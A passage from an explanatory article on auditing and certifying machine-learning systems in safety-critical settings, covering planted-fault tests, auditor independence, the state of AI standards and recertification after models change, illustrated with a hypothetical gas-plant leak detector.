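| Does it reduce harm? | Fewer accidents than at comparable sites, or in comparable periods, without it |

Most assessments seem to check only whether staff carry out a practice. Auditors can establish this from documents and interviews, which the company being audited has ready. The 2021 TÜV Austria paper says it is often more constructive for an auditor to check that a process exists than to verify that it is correct.

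*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) shows the same tendency. It turns the Act's requirements into concrete checks, divided into controls, which concern processes and documents, and tests of how the system behaves. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. One of these controls is to confirm that an operator can take over from the system at any time. An assessor could confirm that without learning whether an operator would notice the need to take over, which was the problem in Uber's test car.

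TÜV Austria says its audits also cover whether processes are effective, and the statistical test measures the model itself. Companies must define the abnormal situations their system should recognise and test it on samples of each. These tests show whether the software recognises a situation, but not whether staff respond to it.

Finding out whether a practice reduces harm is hardest, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose the gas plant has averaged one serious leak every ten years. Even if the new model prevented every serious leak, the plant would need about 30 years without one to show an improvement under the 3/n rule. Thirty similar plants could collect the same evidence in a year, but only if they all used the model in much the same way.

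### Planting known faults

It is easier to find out whether a practice detects problems, and the answer is much more informative than a set of records. The following test is hypothetical.

Over three months, an assessor plants 20 faults in the leak detector's data or model. The assessor swaps the labels of two microphones, reinstalls an old version of the model, or makes a microphone's signal fade slowly. The gas detectors and patrols continue as normal, and the assessor can undo each fault immediately. Staff know that a test is under way, but not when or where to expect a fault, and they catch 18 of the 20.

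Staff caught 18 of 20 faults, an estimated detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%. If their true rate were 68%, they would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and if it were nearly 99%, they would have about the same chance of catching 18 or fewer. The test therefore shows that staff detect most faults of this kind, but they could be missing anywhere from about one in three to one in a hundred.

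The estimate also applies only to faults like those planted. Suppose ten of the faults were sudden and ten gradual, and staff missed two of the gradual ones. Their detection rate for gradual faults is 80%, with an interval of about 44% to 97%. If most real faults at the plant are gradual, the overall figure of 90% is too high. The assessor should therefore choose faults from the plant's repair records and from incidents elsewhere, with help from someone outside the team that built the model.

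The assessor should also count false reports. Staff who declared a fault every morning would catch all 20 faults, but they would soon stop taking their own reports seriously. A record of how long each detection took and what staff did next is also useful.

A planted-fault test can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If staff found nine real faults in the same three months and their detection rate is 90%, there were probably about ten in total, which leaves one undiscovered. At a detection rate of 68%, about four would remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because an assessor can plant only faults that someone has thought of.

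Engineers already use similar methods. Buscemi and colleagues' checks for robustness include "chaos engineering", which means deliberately introducing faults into a realistic version of a system.

### Who pays the auditor

The company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a customer by refusing to grant it. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an assessment's reliability depends on the assessor's independence and qualifications.

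Their method partly remedies this. The company has to describe how to draw the test cases, so another tester can repeat the test and compare the results. An auditor who expects a repeat test has a reason to be careful. But the second tester needs access to the model and the plant, and the company controls both.

A stronger remedy would be for a regulator or insurer to assign the auditor and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Certification bodies could also publish how often they refuse or withdraw certificates. An auditor that has never refused anyone should have to explain why, although a low refusal rate would not prove that an auditor is lenient, since weak applicants may drop out early.

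In the nuclear industry, the regulator makes its own assessment, so buying a certificate is not enough. To keep advice separate from judgement, ONR says an independent team will assess any future application, so that a company's cooperation in the sandbox does not count as approval.

### The state of the standards

Auditors need agreed criteria, and those for AI are still incomplete. TÜV Austria bases its certificate on its own catalogue of criteria. The certificate is not part of an accredited scheme, in which an official body has confirmed that the certifier is competent. It also does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires for some high-risk systems.

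| Document | What it covers | Limits for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI | Certifies the management system, not a particular model |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in safety functions across industries | A technical report, which informs but sets no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Applies to one industry and is not yet a full international standard |
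| European standards for the AI Act | Requirements for high-risk AI | Unfinished in December 2025 |

ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest of these to a safety standard for machine learning. It supplements existing car safety standards and calls for developers to argue, with evidence, that the AI is acceptably safe in the vehicle, so it is more like a safety case than a checklist. ISO publishes a PAS, or publicly available specification, when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready.

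The European standards will matter most legally, because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Buscemi and colleagues describe the work on these standards as ongoing. The EU has postponed the duties for medical devices to August 2028, which gives the standards committees more time.

In its March 2026 route map, Adelard still judged AI standards "not mature enough" to be a solid basis for assessing AI systems in nuclear plants. It suggests turning general principles into claims and sub-claims, then working out what evidence each one needs. Companies can start on this before the standards are finished. The leak detector's safety case, for instance, depends on facts about one plant that an international standard could not include.

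### When a certified model changes

A certificate covers the version that the auditor tested. Under the 2021 rules, the company may not alter a certified model without a follow-up audit, which is normally shorter than the first. If monitoring detects drift, the company can either keep the worsening model with a valid certificate or repair it and lose the certificate until the new version passes.

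Retesting every new version also gives the company more chances to pass by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend limiting the total risk with a "fallback procedure". For example, a company might plan four versions and accept a 5% risk of wrongly approving any of them. Each version is allowed a quarter of that risk, so the first must pass a test with only a 1.25% chance of a lucky result. If it passes, its 1.25% carries over and the second version is allowed 2.5%. If it fails, the second version is allowed only its own 1.25%.

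This protection requires larger tests. The leak detector's score of 188 out of 200 had a 3.2% chance of arising by luck, which is low enough to pass a single test at the 5% threshold but not to pass as the first of four versions.

A certificate can also go out of date while the model stays the same. If a new compressor changes the background noise at the gas plant, the old test results may no longer apply. Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much damage such a change in inputs can do:

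|new error − old error| ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance, roughly the share of inputs that would have to change to turn the old mix into the new one. If the compressor affects 8% of recordings, the model's average error can rise by at most eight percentage points, for example from 6% to 14%. This limit assumes that the right answer for each recording stays the same. It applies only to the average error, so the model could miss every leak near the compressor without exceeding it.

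ONR suggests matching the amount of retesting to the effect of each change. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that builds its checks into the tools developers use every day, so that developers can maintain compliance continuously. These checks would help keep records current, but an outsider would still need to test the model from time to time.

### The cost to small teams

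A team of three may struggle to document 200 requirements, support an audit for several months and repeat part of the work every year. The catalogue sets fewer requirements for low-risk models. A team can also use it to assess its own model without paying for a certificate. A self-assessment lacks an auditor's independence but can still expose common mistakes, such as test data that overlaps with the training data.

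Teams can share some of the work. ONR found that general lessons from one AI application could speed up others, though each new use needs its own validation. Several small gas plants could share the equipment for releasing test gas, as long as each ran the test on its own pipes.

A small team can also limit what it needs to prove. ONR advises companies that are uncertain about a model's reliability to start with strict controls and relax them only as evidence builds up. If the gas plant keeps its patrols and uses the model as an extra check, a leak the model misses is less dangerous, so the team can start with a smaller test. It would need the full evidence only if someone proposed stopping the patrols.
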